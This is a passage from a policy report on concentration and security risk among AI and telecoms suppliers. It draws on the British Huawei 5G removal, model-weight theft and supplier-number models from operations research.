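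Some of RAND's advice conflicts with measures that keep a service available. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, but a developer that offers its model through several clouds needs copies in each. A copy inside a customer's own network, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude, protects the customer from a remote shutdown but adds another place where the weights could be stolen. At Level 5, a developer would make its own software and hardware or buy them only from extremely reliable sources, which could leave it with very few suppliers.

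*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment published in 2026, found that frontier developers had broadly reached Level 3, meaning they could probably stop criminals but not a determined state. Anthropic had adopted some measures close to Level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. But in April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The group was able to use the model, which is less serious than taking its weights, but the group got in through a supplier, as the Mixpanel hackers had.

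Attackers are also getting faster. According to the same assessment, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Unless defenders speed up as much, *s* will rise for every developer and vendor.

If states can already steal model weights from most developers, adding another developer may not increase the risk much. With an independent 50% chance of theft at each, three developers would give an 87.5% chance of at least one theft and eight would give 99.6%, so a ninth could barely raise it. Limiting the number of developers would protect weights only if those remaining were much more secure than developers are today.

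Thieves can also gain a lot by stealing training methods instead of weights, a risk that Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each person and system only part of the knowledge, much as a buyer can give each vendor only part of its data. Developers could probably start on the first three of the study's five security levels today, but the top two might require government help.

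Another method, distillation, trains a new model on the responses of an existing one. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These models come from four developers, so a company that one developer blocks can try the other three.

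### The argument against uniformity

A strong counterargument is that dependence on a single supplier is itself a security weakness. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made this argument in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), when Microsoft's Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. Malicious programs such as Slammer and Nimda had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers running the same software protect against random faults, but they don't limit the spread of an attack the way different software does, because an attack that works on one computer will also work on the spares.

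Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. The Pentagon would have broken a similar rule for AI while Claude was the only model authorised for its classified work. Even a 50% limit would let one flaw disable half of an industry's computers. Geer and colleagues also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that competitors needed to make compatible products. They saw little value in splitting the company into an operating-system business and an applications business, because customers would then face two monopolies.

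The publisher was a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft, and some of the evidence was weak. The estimate that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones was based on the amount of code and a rule of thumb about complexity, not a count of flaws. Geer lost his job at the consultancy @Stake after the report appeared, but he later maintained that the risks were unchanged, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The central argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's products being unusually flawed, since any widely used product will have some flaws.

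The breach formula and the argument against uniformity fit together once one asks who is using the different suppliers. Imagine a million companies and a 2% yearly breach chance at every AI vendor, where a breach exposes all of that vendor's customers:

- If all the companies use the same vendor, the expected number of victims is 20,000 a year, in the form of a 2% chance that all million suffer at once.
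- If they divide themselves equally among eight vendors, the expected number is still 20,000, but one breach exposes only 125,000 companies.
- If every company sends all its data to all eight vendors, the expected number rises to about 149,000, and a breach at any vendor exposes all million.

When different buyers use different vendors, the largest disaster is therefore smaller, provided that the vendors don't share the same flaw. But disasters can become both larger and more frequent when each buyer uses several vendors. At least half of the AI buyers in the Ramp payments data pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, which moves the market towards the third case to the extent that they send both companies the same data.

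The example assumes that a dominant vendor is as secure as a small one. It might be less secure because it attracts more attackers, or more secure because it can afford better defences. Geer and colleagues accepted that concentrated defence can work for a few unique and valuable targets, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. Model weights are arguably such a target, so it is consistent to want a few heavily guarded copies of each model and many vendors serving the public.

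### How one firm's weakness discourages others

The breach formula treats *s* as fixed, but firms choose how much to spend on security, and that choice may depend on what other firms do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. Each can pay 95 to screen the bags it accepts from passengers. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of a bomb on its own plane, which would cost it 1,000, and a 20% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline.

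If the second airline screens its bags, screening saves the first one 10% of 1,000, or 100, which is more than the 95 it costs. If the second airline does not screen, the first has a 20% chance of disaster whatever it does. Its own screening helps only in the other 80% of cases, so it saves 80, which is less than the cost. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Each airline pays 95 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does, but neither gains by being the only one to start.

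In general, if *p* is the chance of a disaster that starts at home, *L* is the loss and *q* is the chance that a disaster arrives from the other firm, then:

value of protection when the other firm is unprotected = *pL*(1 − *q*)

Computer networks can be worse than airlines, because an intruder who gets into one machine may reach all the rest. The value of protection is then multiplied by (1 − *q*) for each unprotected neighbour. With the same numbers, protection is worth 80 next to one unprotected neighbour but only 21 next to seven, and its value approaches zero as more are added. For airlines, it stays above 80 even with ten unprotected neighbours, because a dangerous bag can end up on only one plane.

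For a buyer with two AI vendors, the effect is usually small. If the second vendor has a 10% chance of leaking the same data, security improvements at the first lose only a tenth of their value. Theft of model weights is closer to the network case, since one stolen model could harm everyone. A developer that spends heavily to keep its model from a hostile state does little for public safety if the state can steal a similar one from a competitor. The developer still has a commercial reason to protect its own weights, so its incentive to invest shouldn't fall to zero.

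Developers have also promised different levels of protection. An earlier review of their plans, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest taxing firms that do not protect themselves, or requiring protection by law. They expect less from ordinary insurance and lawsuits, because it can be hard to prove whose bag carried the bomb. An airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags from airlines that don't. RAND has outlined similar options for AI, including compulsory government standards for high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies secure companies. A consortium would have the force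 of the airline association only if customers or cloud providers refused to deal with developers it had not certified.

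## Removing a distrusted supplier: Huawei and British 5G

Security standards let suppliers stay in the market as long as they comply. A government that doubts whether a supplier can ever be safe may remove it instead, as Britain is doing with Huawei, the Chinese company that led the British market for 4G radio equipment. Officials first decided to limit Huawei, then decided within six months to remove it, and they published their reasoning at each step. Their documents show in unusual detail how removing a security risk can create a concentration risk.

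Radio access equipment sits mostly at mobile masts and carries signals between phones and the core, the central systems that identify customers and route their calls and data. Few companies make it because a newcomer must pay for years of research before its first large sale, then match the prices of established firms that spread their research costs over customers worldwide.

### The risk before the ban

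The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), then responsible for telecoms, began a review in 2018. Its *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (2019) found that Huawei, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland dominated the supply of access networks. Huawei had about 35% of the market for 4G radio equipment and 45% for full-fibre broadband, which runs glass fibre all the way to the building. DCMS expected operators to use considerably more Huawei equipment in 5G than in earlier networks.

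British mobile operators usually bought radio equipment from two suppliers, so none depended entirely on one company. But they all chose from the same three suppliers, and the country could still come to depend on Huawei if each operator had good reason to choose it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, advised the review. It listed national dependence on any one vendor as a security risk in its own right. A fault or an attack does more damage when the same equipment is widely used, and dependence can give a company or a foreign state leverage over the country.

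The NCSC rated the risk from backdoors, which are hidden functions that let an outsider in, as moderate, partly because attackers had easier methods. Russian hackers, for instance, had attacked British telecoms networks that contained no Russian equipment. The NCSC rated the risk from vendors' administrative access as high, because a vendor that maintains a network remotely can disrupt it or copy data on a large scale.

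Officials worried more about Huawei than about its competitors because its engineering was poor and Chinese law could oblige it to act against Britain. A centre in Banbury, owned by Huawei and directed by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), evaluated the company's products. By 2019 the centre's oversight board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had contained the risks, mainly because Huawei's software engineering was careless. The NCSC thought these flaws made Huawei's equipment more likely than other vendors' to fail across a whole network.

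### Why officials chose a cap

A high-risk vendor is a supplier that an authority judges to pose a greater security risk than others. The NCSC (2020), in advice first published in January 2020, told operators to keep such vendors out of the core, away from sites important to national security and out of government networks. Elsewhere in a 5G network, a high-risk vendor's equipment could serve at most 35% of base station sites and carry at most 35% of expected traffic. No operator could use more than one high-risk vendor, and operators above the 35% limit had about three years to comply.

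The NCSC said the cap balanced the danger from these vendors against "the need for a diversity of supply in the market". Keeping Huawei out of the core already removed the most serious danger, because the core controls the whole network. Diversity also had a security benefit, because equipment from different makers has to work together, which makes a weakness in one company's product more likely to be noticed.

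For a single operator, though, a cap isn't obviously better than a ban:

| How one operator splits its radio network | Lost if Huawei fails | Lost if Ericsson fails |
|---|---|---|
| Half Huawei, half Ericsson | 50% | 50% |
| 35% Huawei, 65% Ericsson | 35% | 65% |
| Half Ericsson, half Nokia | none | 50% |

The NCSC had earlier advised 4G operators to split their networks roughly evenly between two vendors. Under the 5G cap, an operator that used Huawei and one other supplier had to rely on the other for at least 65% of its network. Compared with an even split, this meant a larger loss from an ordinary fault at the trusted supplier but a smaller loss from sabotage through Huawei. An operator that used only Ericsson and Nokia could avoid Huawei and, by splitting its network evenly, lose no more than half of it if one supplier failed.

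The case for the cap was stronger at the national level. Suppose every operator used its full Huawei allowance and Ericsson and Nokia split the rest equally. Each would supply 32.5% of the country's equipment, so a failure at either would affect about a third of it. Without Huawei, each would supply half. The concentration index would rise from about 3,340 to 5,000, roughly the same increase as going from three equal firms to two.

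### How American sanctions changed the decision

The United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, but the company coped. In most cases the rules covered only products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design its own replacement chips. The NCSC took those restrictions into account when it set the cap and still thought it could manage the risk.

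On 15 May 2020 Washington extended the rules to chips that Huawei designed and other companies made, if the manufacturer used any controlled American technology. The NCSC concluded in its analysis of the sanctions that Huawei had only poor options. Huawei could rebuild its products around other companies' standard chips, but fitting new components into old designs often causes faults, and Washington could easily restrict those chips too. Or it could recreate the tools and factories for making chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. Huawei had said it would not break the sanctions, and the NCSC did not expect Washington to lift them.

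Either way, Britain would get redesigned products that it could barely inspect. The Banbury centre belonged to Huawei's British arm, so the sanctions also stopped Huawei from sending the centre the affected equipment and designs. The NCSC was trying to move the centre into a separate company. Even if that worked, the centre's staff would have to examine unfamiliar tools that Huawei had built in a hurry.

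An American measure against Huawei had made the company's future equipment less safe for Britain to use and its supply less certain. None of this reasoning depended on new evidence of Chinese spying.

The same sanctions affected Huawei's 5G and fibre equipment, but the NCSC's new advice on each depended on how many other suppliers remained. It recommended excluding Huawei's redesigned 5G radio equipment, which would leave two suppliers. Excluding Huawei's fibre access equipment would leave only Nokia, because ADTRAN needed time to expand its British supply. The NCSC judged that relying on Nokia alone would be more dangerous than buying from Huawei, a high-risk vendor, so it proposed to let operators continue buying Huawei's fibre equipment for a short transitional period. It said it would have excluded Huawei from both markets in almost any other circumstances.

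The NCSC also opposed stripping out all of Huawei's existing equipment, because replacing much of the national network quickly would itself be dangerous and would leave operators almost no capacity to improve their defences against other attacks. Ministers went further than this advice, telling operators to stop buying the affected 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The long timetable addressed much of the NCSC's objection by letting operators replace the equipment gradually.

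### The price of removal

The government acknowledged the drawback within months, when DCMS's *5G Supply Chain Diversification Strategy* (2020) described reliance on Nokia and Ericsson alone as "an intolerable resilience risk". The strategy also said the market was unlikely to diversify without intervention. "Intolerable" is hard to take literally, because the government had chosen this outcome and has tolerated it since.

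The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council (2024), an independent body that advised ministers, cited a government estimate that removing Huawei would cost the industry £2 billion across all its networks. British operators had to pay for this themselves, while American operators received public money for the same work.

The ban caused only part of the concentration. Mergers had been shrinking the industry since 2006, when Nokia and Siemens combined their network businesses. Nokia later bought Alcatel-Lucent. With no limit on Huawei, Britain might have come to depend mainly on that company. The fairest comparison is with the January cap, which would have kept three large suppliers as long as the sanctions didn't stop Huawei from delivering. The ban therefore left Britain with at most one fewer large supplier than the cap would have. The security gain is harder to measure because nobody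 can count the attacks that the ban prevented.

### The attempt to add suppliers

The government tried to replace the lost supplier with several new ones. In a traditional radio network, the components at a mast usually come from one maker and communicate in a way that competitors can't easily match. Open RAN (open radio access network) is a set of public rules for connecting those components. It lets an operator combine one company's radios with another's software and replace each separately.

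DCMS committed an initial £250 million, set up a laboratory where suppliers could check that their products worked together, and began a trial with the Japanese company NEC. The government and the operators later agreed to switch off 2G and 3G by 2033, which helps newcomers that don't make equipment for old networks. The government also aimed for open networks to carry 35% of mobile traffic by 2030, a goal all four operators endorsed.

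The technology improved, but the market remained concentrated. In September 2024 Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei still provided nearly all the 5G radio equipment in British networks, according to the council. Ericsson had replaced Huawei as the largest supplier. The newcomers' share is probably still very small, because the council expected the market to stay concentrated for about five years without further intervention.

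Removing Huawei may have made it harder for new suppliers to enter the market. Operators needed replacements before Open RAN was ready for large networks, so they bought from Nokia and Ericsson. After spending heavily on that equipment, most had little reason to make another large purchase soon. A buyer that removes one supplier before new ones are ready can lock itself into those that remain.

Britain also has little influence over the market, as it provides only about 2% of the equipment makers' worldwide mobile revenue. A single $14 billion contract from the American operator AT&T was about 40 times the size of the British fund. That contract made Ericsson the lead supplier, even though AT&T planned to run 70% of its traffic over equipment capable of Open RAN by 2026. Britain could likewise meet its 35% target while relying on Ericsson alone. Open connections would make it easier to replace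 Ericsson after a failure, but they wouldn't prevent the failure or guarantee that a replacement was available.

The UK's *Government response to the Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council report* (2025) accepted the council's findings and acknowledged that restricting Huawei had increased reliance on a few vendors. It promised nearly £60 million more for laboratories and research, along with security tests of the main suppliers' equipment and exercises to prepare for the loss of a major vendor. The tests and exercises are probably the more useful measures for the next few years, since they could reduce the damage from a failure even if no new supplier enters the market.

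### When a trusted supplier fails

On 6 December 2018, more than 30 million British customers of O2 and smaller brands on its network, such as giffgaff and Tesco Mobile, lost mobile data for most of the day because a digital certificate had expired in the Ericsson software that ran in O2's core network. SoftBank in Japan used the same software and lost service on the same day.

Ericsson was not a high-risk vendor, and nobody had attacked it. Removing distrusted suppliers does not prevent this kind of failure, which is common. System failures, such as those caused by faulty hardware, software or procedures, accounted for 90% of the significant security incidents that companies reported to the telecoms regulator in 2018. The government's 2025 response gives an example from Canada, where an error in an Ericsson update caused a widespread outage at the operator Rogers in 2021.

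A second supplier of radio equipment would not have helped O2's customers, because working masts are of little use when the core fails. The damage was limited because the other British operators stayed online. That protection is now weaker. In 2019 DCMS found more diversity among suppliers of core equipment than of radio equipment, but by 2024 Ericsson provided most core functions for three of the four operators. If all three ran the same faulty software, most of the country could lose mobile service at once. Operators are unlikely to buy new core systems for five to seven years.

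The Huawei ban explains only part of this. The 2020 rules kept Huawei out of the core, but operators could still choose from several other companies, and the world market for core equipment was only moderately concentrated. The council distinguishes a market with few suppliers from one with many suppliers where buyers choose the same one. Adding suppliers would do little to fix the second problem unless operators also chose differently.

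### European rules on high-risk vendors

The European Union may soon face the same choice on a larger scale. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU had relied since 2020 on voluntary 5G security measures, which its members applied unevenly. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), once a list of high-risk suppliers is published, operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. The proposal also includes requirements to diversify supply, so it addresses both security and concentration risk.

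Three years is less than half the time Britain allowed. In October the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removal could use up money for new networks and disrupt service. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article against the rules in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports their statement. The newspaper and the operators both have an interest in the outcome, but British experience supports the point about money. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that European governments have also asked for a more flexible deadline that takes the available alternatives into account. The NCSC also considered the alternatives when it let operators keep buying Huawei's fibre equipment.

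The original proposal would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cyber security concerns. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) says that the Commission could then have classified suppliers under those countries' control as high-risk, shutting them out of public contracts. In late November member states reportedly dropped this part because they feared economic retaliation from China. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). Huawei therefore remains exposed, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also notes.

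The change reduces the risk of sudden concentration, because a decision about one company doesn't automatically exclude other suppliers from the same country. But if Europe excludes both Huawei and ZTE, the other large Chinese equipment maker, it will rely heavily on Nokia and Ericsson, as Britain does. A fault at Ericsson could then affect even more countries at once.

### What carries over to AI

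Frontier AI resembles 5G equipment in that few companies supply it and each must spend heavily before its first sale. Most countries also buy too little for their purchases alone to create a new developer. A ban can therefore remove a supplier much faster than public money can create one. This matters most for bans on all of a country's developers, since excluding every Chinese developer would remove nearly half of the frontier models in Akimitsu's count for 2025.

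Both industries also depend on chips that American rules can restrict. The sanctions of 2020 changed Britain's view of Huawei even though Huawei's intentions had not changed. An AI developer could likewise become an unreliable supplier if a third country cut off its chips.

Switching suppliers is much easier in AI than in 5G. Radio equipment stays on masts for years, and replacing it means sending engineers to thousands of sites. A company that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch by changing its software and testing the new model. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, while British operators had more than seven years to remove Huawei. Market shares also change faster in AI. Google lost more than half of its share of American enterprise API spending in a year, whereas no new supplier had gained a large share of British 5G four years after the ban. Concentration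 after an AI ban might therefore not last as long, at least if several capable developers remain.

The risk also depends on where the model runs. A vendor that runs an AI model on its own computers resembles a company that manages a telecoms network remotely, which the NCSC considered a high risk. An open-weight model on the buyer's own computers is closer to purchased equipment, since the developer has no continuing access. A government that distrusts Chinese developers could reasonably ban their online services but allow companies to run downloaded copies of their models. This would preserve many of the alternatives, although a downloaded model could still contain hidden behaviour.

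An AI model would probably be harder to inspect than Huawei's equipment was. Engineers at the Banbury centre could examine Huawei's code, but the centre's oversight board could still give only limited assurance. Nobody can read a model's weights as engineers read code, so inspectors must rely largely on tests, which can miss rare behaviour.

The 35% cap is difficult to apply to AI because a single request to a model can expose a company's most valuable secret, however small the model's share of requests. The exclusion from the core is a better guide. A buyer could keep a distrusted model away from confidential data and from systems it could damage, but use it for routine work and as a fallback. The buyer would need to check this boundary regularly. DCMS warned in 2019 that some core functions would move towards the edge of 5G networks over time, and an AI assistant meant for routine work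 can similarly gain access to confidential data when someone connects it to their email.

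## How many suppliers are enough?

After deciding which suppliers it can trust, a buyer must decide how many to pay for. Researchers in operations management, which studies how firms organise production and purchasing, have studied this question for decades, mostly for factories. Their models show how quickly extra suppliers stop helping, and adding one term to the models accounts for the risk of a data breach.

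### Why the benefit shrinks

*How many suppliers are best?* (Berger, Gerstenfeld and Zeng, 2004) distinguishes "unique events", which stop a single supplier, from "super-events", which stop many or all suppliers at once. The Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 came close to a super-event. They directly affected more than 27,000 businesses, 22% of which had not resumed operations a year later, according to MacKenzie, Barker and Santos in *Modeling a Severe Supply Chain Disruption*.

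Let *q* be the yearly chance of a super-event and *p* the chance that a given supplier fails on its own. If *L* is the loss when no supplier can deliver and *c* is the yearly cost of keeping each supplier, a buyer with *n* suppliers faces:

expected cost = *L*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ] + *cn*

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the buyer has no working supplier, either because a super-event stops them all or because all *n* fail separately.

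Suppose that losing all service would cost £1,000,000, that *q* is 1% and that *p* is 10%. The expected yearly loss is £109,000 with one supplier, £19,900 with two, £11,000 with three and £10,100 with four. The second supplier therefore saves £89,100, the third £8,900 and the fourth £900. Each saves a tenth as much as the one before, because it matters only when all the others have failed. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) models firms that choose backups over many periods, and also finds that the value of adding another approaches zero beyond some number.

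The upkeep cost *c* includes more than a subscription. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) describes the steps a bank must complete before it can try a new model on its own test questions, including a security assessment, checks on the provider, a data-handling agreement and access controls. Many models are available only from providers the bank has no existing relationship with, so it would have to start these steps from the beginning.

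### Adding the risk of a breach

Berger and colleagues' costs do not include data leaks. The formula below extends theirs with the chance of at least one breach, where *s* is each vendor's yearly breach chance and *S* is the cost of a breach:

cost(*n*) = *L*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ] + *S*[1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ] + *cn*

With *S* at 200, *s* at 2% and *c* at 5, the costs are:

| Suppliers | Loss of service | Breaches | Upkeep | Total | Total if *q* is 5% |
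|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.0 | 4.0 | 5 | 118.0 | 154.0 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 10 | 37.8 | 77.4 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 15 | 37.8 | 77.7 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 20 | 45.6 | 85.6 |

*Thousands of pounds a year, if every vendor holds the same data.*

Three suppliers would be better than two by 3.9 without the breach term, but the two options are practically equal with it. The second supplier is still well worth adding, since it prevents 89.1 in lost service and adds only 3.9 in expected breach losses. One supplier would become the best choice only if a breach caused a loss of about 4,300, more than four times the loss from losing all service. An intelligence agency might be in that position, but most companies probably aren't.

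If the backups hold no real data until the buyer needs them, the breach term stays close to 4 no matter how many backups there are. The total would be about 30 with three suppliers, compared with 34 with two, so a buyer with empty backups can justify having more of them.

Buyers with much more to lose need few extra suppliers. Snyder and Shen cite estimates from 2000 in *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains* that an hour offline cost Amazon $180,000 and a brokerage company $6.45 million, about 36 times as much. If *L* were 36 times larger in the example and nothing else changed, the best number of suppliers would rise only to four. When *p* is 10%, each tenfold increase in the loss justifies roughly one more supplier.

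### When suppliers fail together

If *q*, the probability of a super-event that stops every supplier, rises from 1% to 5%, no number of suppliers can bring the loss-of-service term below 50. The best number of suppliers falls from a tie between two and three to two. Extra suppliers protect only against separate failures, and that protection helps slightly less when all suppliers are more likely to fail at once.

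The buyer should therefore try to reduce *q*. With two suppliers, reducing it from 5% back to 1% saves 39.6 a year, while adding a third supplier costs slightly more than it saves. A company whose two AI vendors run on the same cloud should usually move one of them to another cloud before looking for a third.

Few buyers could estimate *q*, but they can ask how likely the second vendor is to be down too if the first has failed. In the example, that probability is 18% when *q* is 1% and 41% when *q* is 5%. It would be 10% if the vendors failed independently.

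### When the survivors cannot take over

The formula counts a loss only when every supplier fails, which assumes that any one of them could do all the work. *The optimal number of suppliers considering the costs of individual supplier failures* (Ruiz-Torres and Mahmoodi, 2007) criticised earlier models for this assumption, because in practice the failure of any one supplier causes a partial loss.

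At the opposite extreme, the buyer splits its work equally and no supplier can take on another's share. With *q* at 1% and *p* at 10%, each supplier fails 10.9% of the time, and its share of the work is lost. On average the buyer loses 10.9% of its work whether it has one supplier or ten, although a total stoppage is rarer with ten. Snyder and Shen describe a similar effect for stocks of goods, where dividing them among many sites leaves the average cost of disruptions unchanged but makes each disruption less severe.

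Spare capacity can change the best number of suppliers. *Supplier Network Configuration and Contingency Planning Considering Multiple Demand Points* (Ruiz-Torres, Mahmoodi and Zeng, 2018) works through an example loosely based on an appliance manufacturer with three plants and five possible suppliers. The cheapest plan used two suppliers when they could not adjust their deliveries after a failure, but four when the surviving suppliers could make extra units and send them to any plant. In the four-supplier plan, if the supplier of 533 units failed, the other three replaced all of them by making 56, 336 and 141 extra units.

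An AI buyer should check whether its contracts guarantee enough capacity from a second vendor to replace the first. A second vendor that normally handles a tenth of the work may not have room for the rest. The buyer might pay to reserve capacity, or decide in advance which tasks can wait.

### Holding stock or keeping a second source

A manufacturer can also prepare for a stoppage by holding stock. Tomlin (2006), in *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, studied a firm that can buy from an unreliable supplier or a reliable but more expensive one. In the simplest case, the unreliable supplier has unlimited capacity and the reliable one cannot increase its output at short notice. A firm that cares only about average cost should then choose a single approach: hold stock, buy everything from the reliable supplier, or accept the stoppages.

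The length of each stoppage matters as well as the total time lost. A supplier that is down 5% of the time might stop for one day about 18 times a year, or for six months once a decade. One day's stock, refilled after each use, covers the one-day stoppages, but a six-month stoppage requires six months' stock, which may sit in a warehouse for years. If each day's stock costs £1,000 a year to hold and the reliable source costs an extra £30,000 a year, stock is cheaper only for stoppages shorter than 30 days. Tomlin found more generally that, for the same total downtime, the reliable source becomes more attractive relative to stock as stoppages become rarer and longer.

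A combination can be best if the firm dislikes large losses or the unreliable supplier has limited capacity. If the reliable supplier can increase its output quickly, the firm can also wait and move orders to it only during a stoppage. Tomlin found that this is often part of the cheapest plan and can save a lot of money, but preparing in advance tends to be better when stoppages are rare. The suspension of Fable 5 was a rare stoppage that lasted 18 days, so Tomlin's results support having a second vendor ready rather than looking for one during a stoppage.

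### An open-weight model as a reserve

A company can't stockpile AI service, because it can't store answers to questions it hasn't asked yet. The closest equivalent is keeping a copy of an open-weight model in reserve.

Unlike a stock of parts, a downloaded model can cover a stoppage of one day or one year without running out, so the main argument against relying on stock for long stoppages is much weaker. However, the reserve is less capable than the vendor's model, and the buyer must pay to keep enough computers or rent them quickly. The gap in capability may also grow during a long stoppage if the vendor's competitors get better models and the buyer doesn't replace its reserve.

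Suppose the reserve can do enough of the work to prevent 80% of the loss when no vendor is available. If *q* is 5%, one vendor with the reserve costs 38 a year, not counting the reserve itself, while two vendors without a reserve cost 77.4. The buyer could therefore spend up to 39 a year on the reserve, nearly eight times the upkeep of a vendor, and still pay less than for two vendors. If *q* is only 1%, the reserve is worth about 7. The reserve is valuable mainly because it keeps working when all the vendors stop together, for example after a government order that covers every American developer.

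A weak reserve can't replace a second vendor. When *q* is 5%, one vendor plus a free reserve that prevents only half of the loss still costs 81.5. How far a reserve falls short also depends on the task. A hospital might accept a weaker model for summarising letters but not for reading scans, so it could need a second vendor for the scans and a reserve for everything else.

The reserve adds little to the risk of a breach because the data stays on the buyer's computers, although the buyer has to secure them. Like a second vendor, the reserve needs a working connection and regular tests.

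### Why a buyer might prefer suppliers that fail together

So far each supplier's price has been fixed. When suppliers set their own prices, a buyer may prefer two that tend to fail at the same time, as Babich, Burnetas and Ritchken (2007) show in *Competition and Diversification Effects in Supply Chains with Supplier Default Risk*. Such suppliers compete harder on price, and in the paper's two-supplier model the savings outweigh the loss of protection.

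An early draft, *Effects of Correlated Defaults in Supply Chains* (2003), gives the formulas for a shop that knows how many units it can sell. Suppose a unit costs 5 to make and sells for 100, and each of two suppliers fails 20% of the time. The shop pays in advance and orders the full amount from both suppliers to protect itself. One supplier's goods are useful only if the other fails, because otherwise the shop already has all it needs. So the most a supplier can charge is 100 times the chance that it alone delivers. If failures are independent, that chance is 80% × 20%, or 16%, so the price is 16.

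| How the suppliers fail | Chance that both fail | Price charged by each | Shop's expected profit | Suppliers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 16 | 64 | 22 |
| Often together | 10% | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Always together | 20% | about 5 | about 75 | about 0 |

*Per unit of demand.*

When the suppliers always fail together, a second one offers no protection, so the shop buys from whichever is cheaper and competition pushes the price down to cost. The shop runs out of goods five times as often as it would with independent suppliers, but it earns more. Combined earnings for the shop and its suppliers fall from 86 to 75 because more sales are lost. The same pattern appears in the draft's numerical solutions for cases with uncertain demand.

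The result depends heavily on who sets the price. In the model, both suppliers know how likely they are to fail together and make offers that the shop can only accept or decline, so they can charge for nearly all the value of the protection they provide. If prices are fixed, the shop prefers suppliers that fail independently, as common sense suggests. In the published model, a buyer with more suppliers may get both low prices and protection.

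Most AI customers are probably closer to the case with fixed prices, because vendors sell to them at published rates and can't charge each one for being its only working backup. A defence ministry negotiating a large contract has more reason to worry. Even then, it would be a mistake to choose two vendors on the same cloud just to get a discount, because the model counts only the buyer's profit and leaves out people who depend on the ministry, or on a hospital or a power company, and who bear some of the harm when both suppliers fail. A regulator therefore can't assume that buyers will choose independent suppliers on their own.

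### How sensible choices can produce a fragile network

A buyer's suppliers have suppliers too, and nobody chooses the whole network. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) show in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* that such a network can be fragile even if each firm protects itself sensibly.

In their model, each firm needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A supply relationship works with probability *x*, but the supplier must also have received its own inputs. If *r* is the chance that a supplier can produce, then:

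chance that the firm can produce = [1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ]ᵐ

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one supplier of a given input delivers. The formula raises this to the power *m* because the firm needs every input. For example, a car maker with engines but no brakes can't finish a car. Applying the formula repeatedly, using each result as the next stage's *r*, shows how reliability changes along the chain.

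With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the threshold is *x* = 27/32 (about 84.4%). In a very long chain, about 86% of firms can produce if *x* is 85%, but almost none can if it is 84%. Elliott and colleagues call this sudden drop a precipice. A small problem that affects every relationship, such as tighter credit or slower courts, can cause this drop across the whole network. More suppliers per input lower the threshold, and more inputs raise it.

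However, the collapse happens only in a very long chain. After five stages, 89.5% of firms can produce when *x* is 85%, and 87.2% can when *x* is 84%. At 84%, output approaches zero only after more than fifty stages. The chain from chip-making machines to an AI user has perhaps half a dozen main stages, so it is more likely to lose reliability gradually than to collapse suddenly.

A firm that strengthens its supply relationships pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because its customers and their customers gain too. A 2020 draft of the paper adds that when suppliers are very reliable, a firm can spend less on each relationship because it needs only one to work for each input. Across a range of costs and profits, firms' choices leave the network at the precipice. A planner who cared about total output would never stop there, since spending a little more would prevent a collapse.

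*Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) finds that firms gain less from an additional supplier when it is likely to fail along with their existing ones, which can further weaken their incentive to add one. A firm that settles for one supplier passes that supplier's risk on to its own customers in full.

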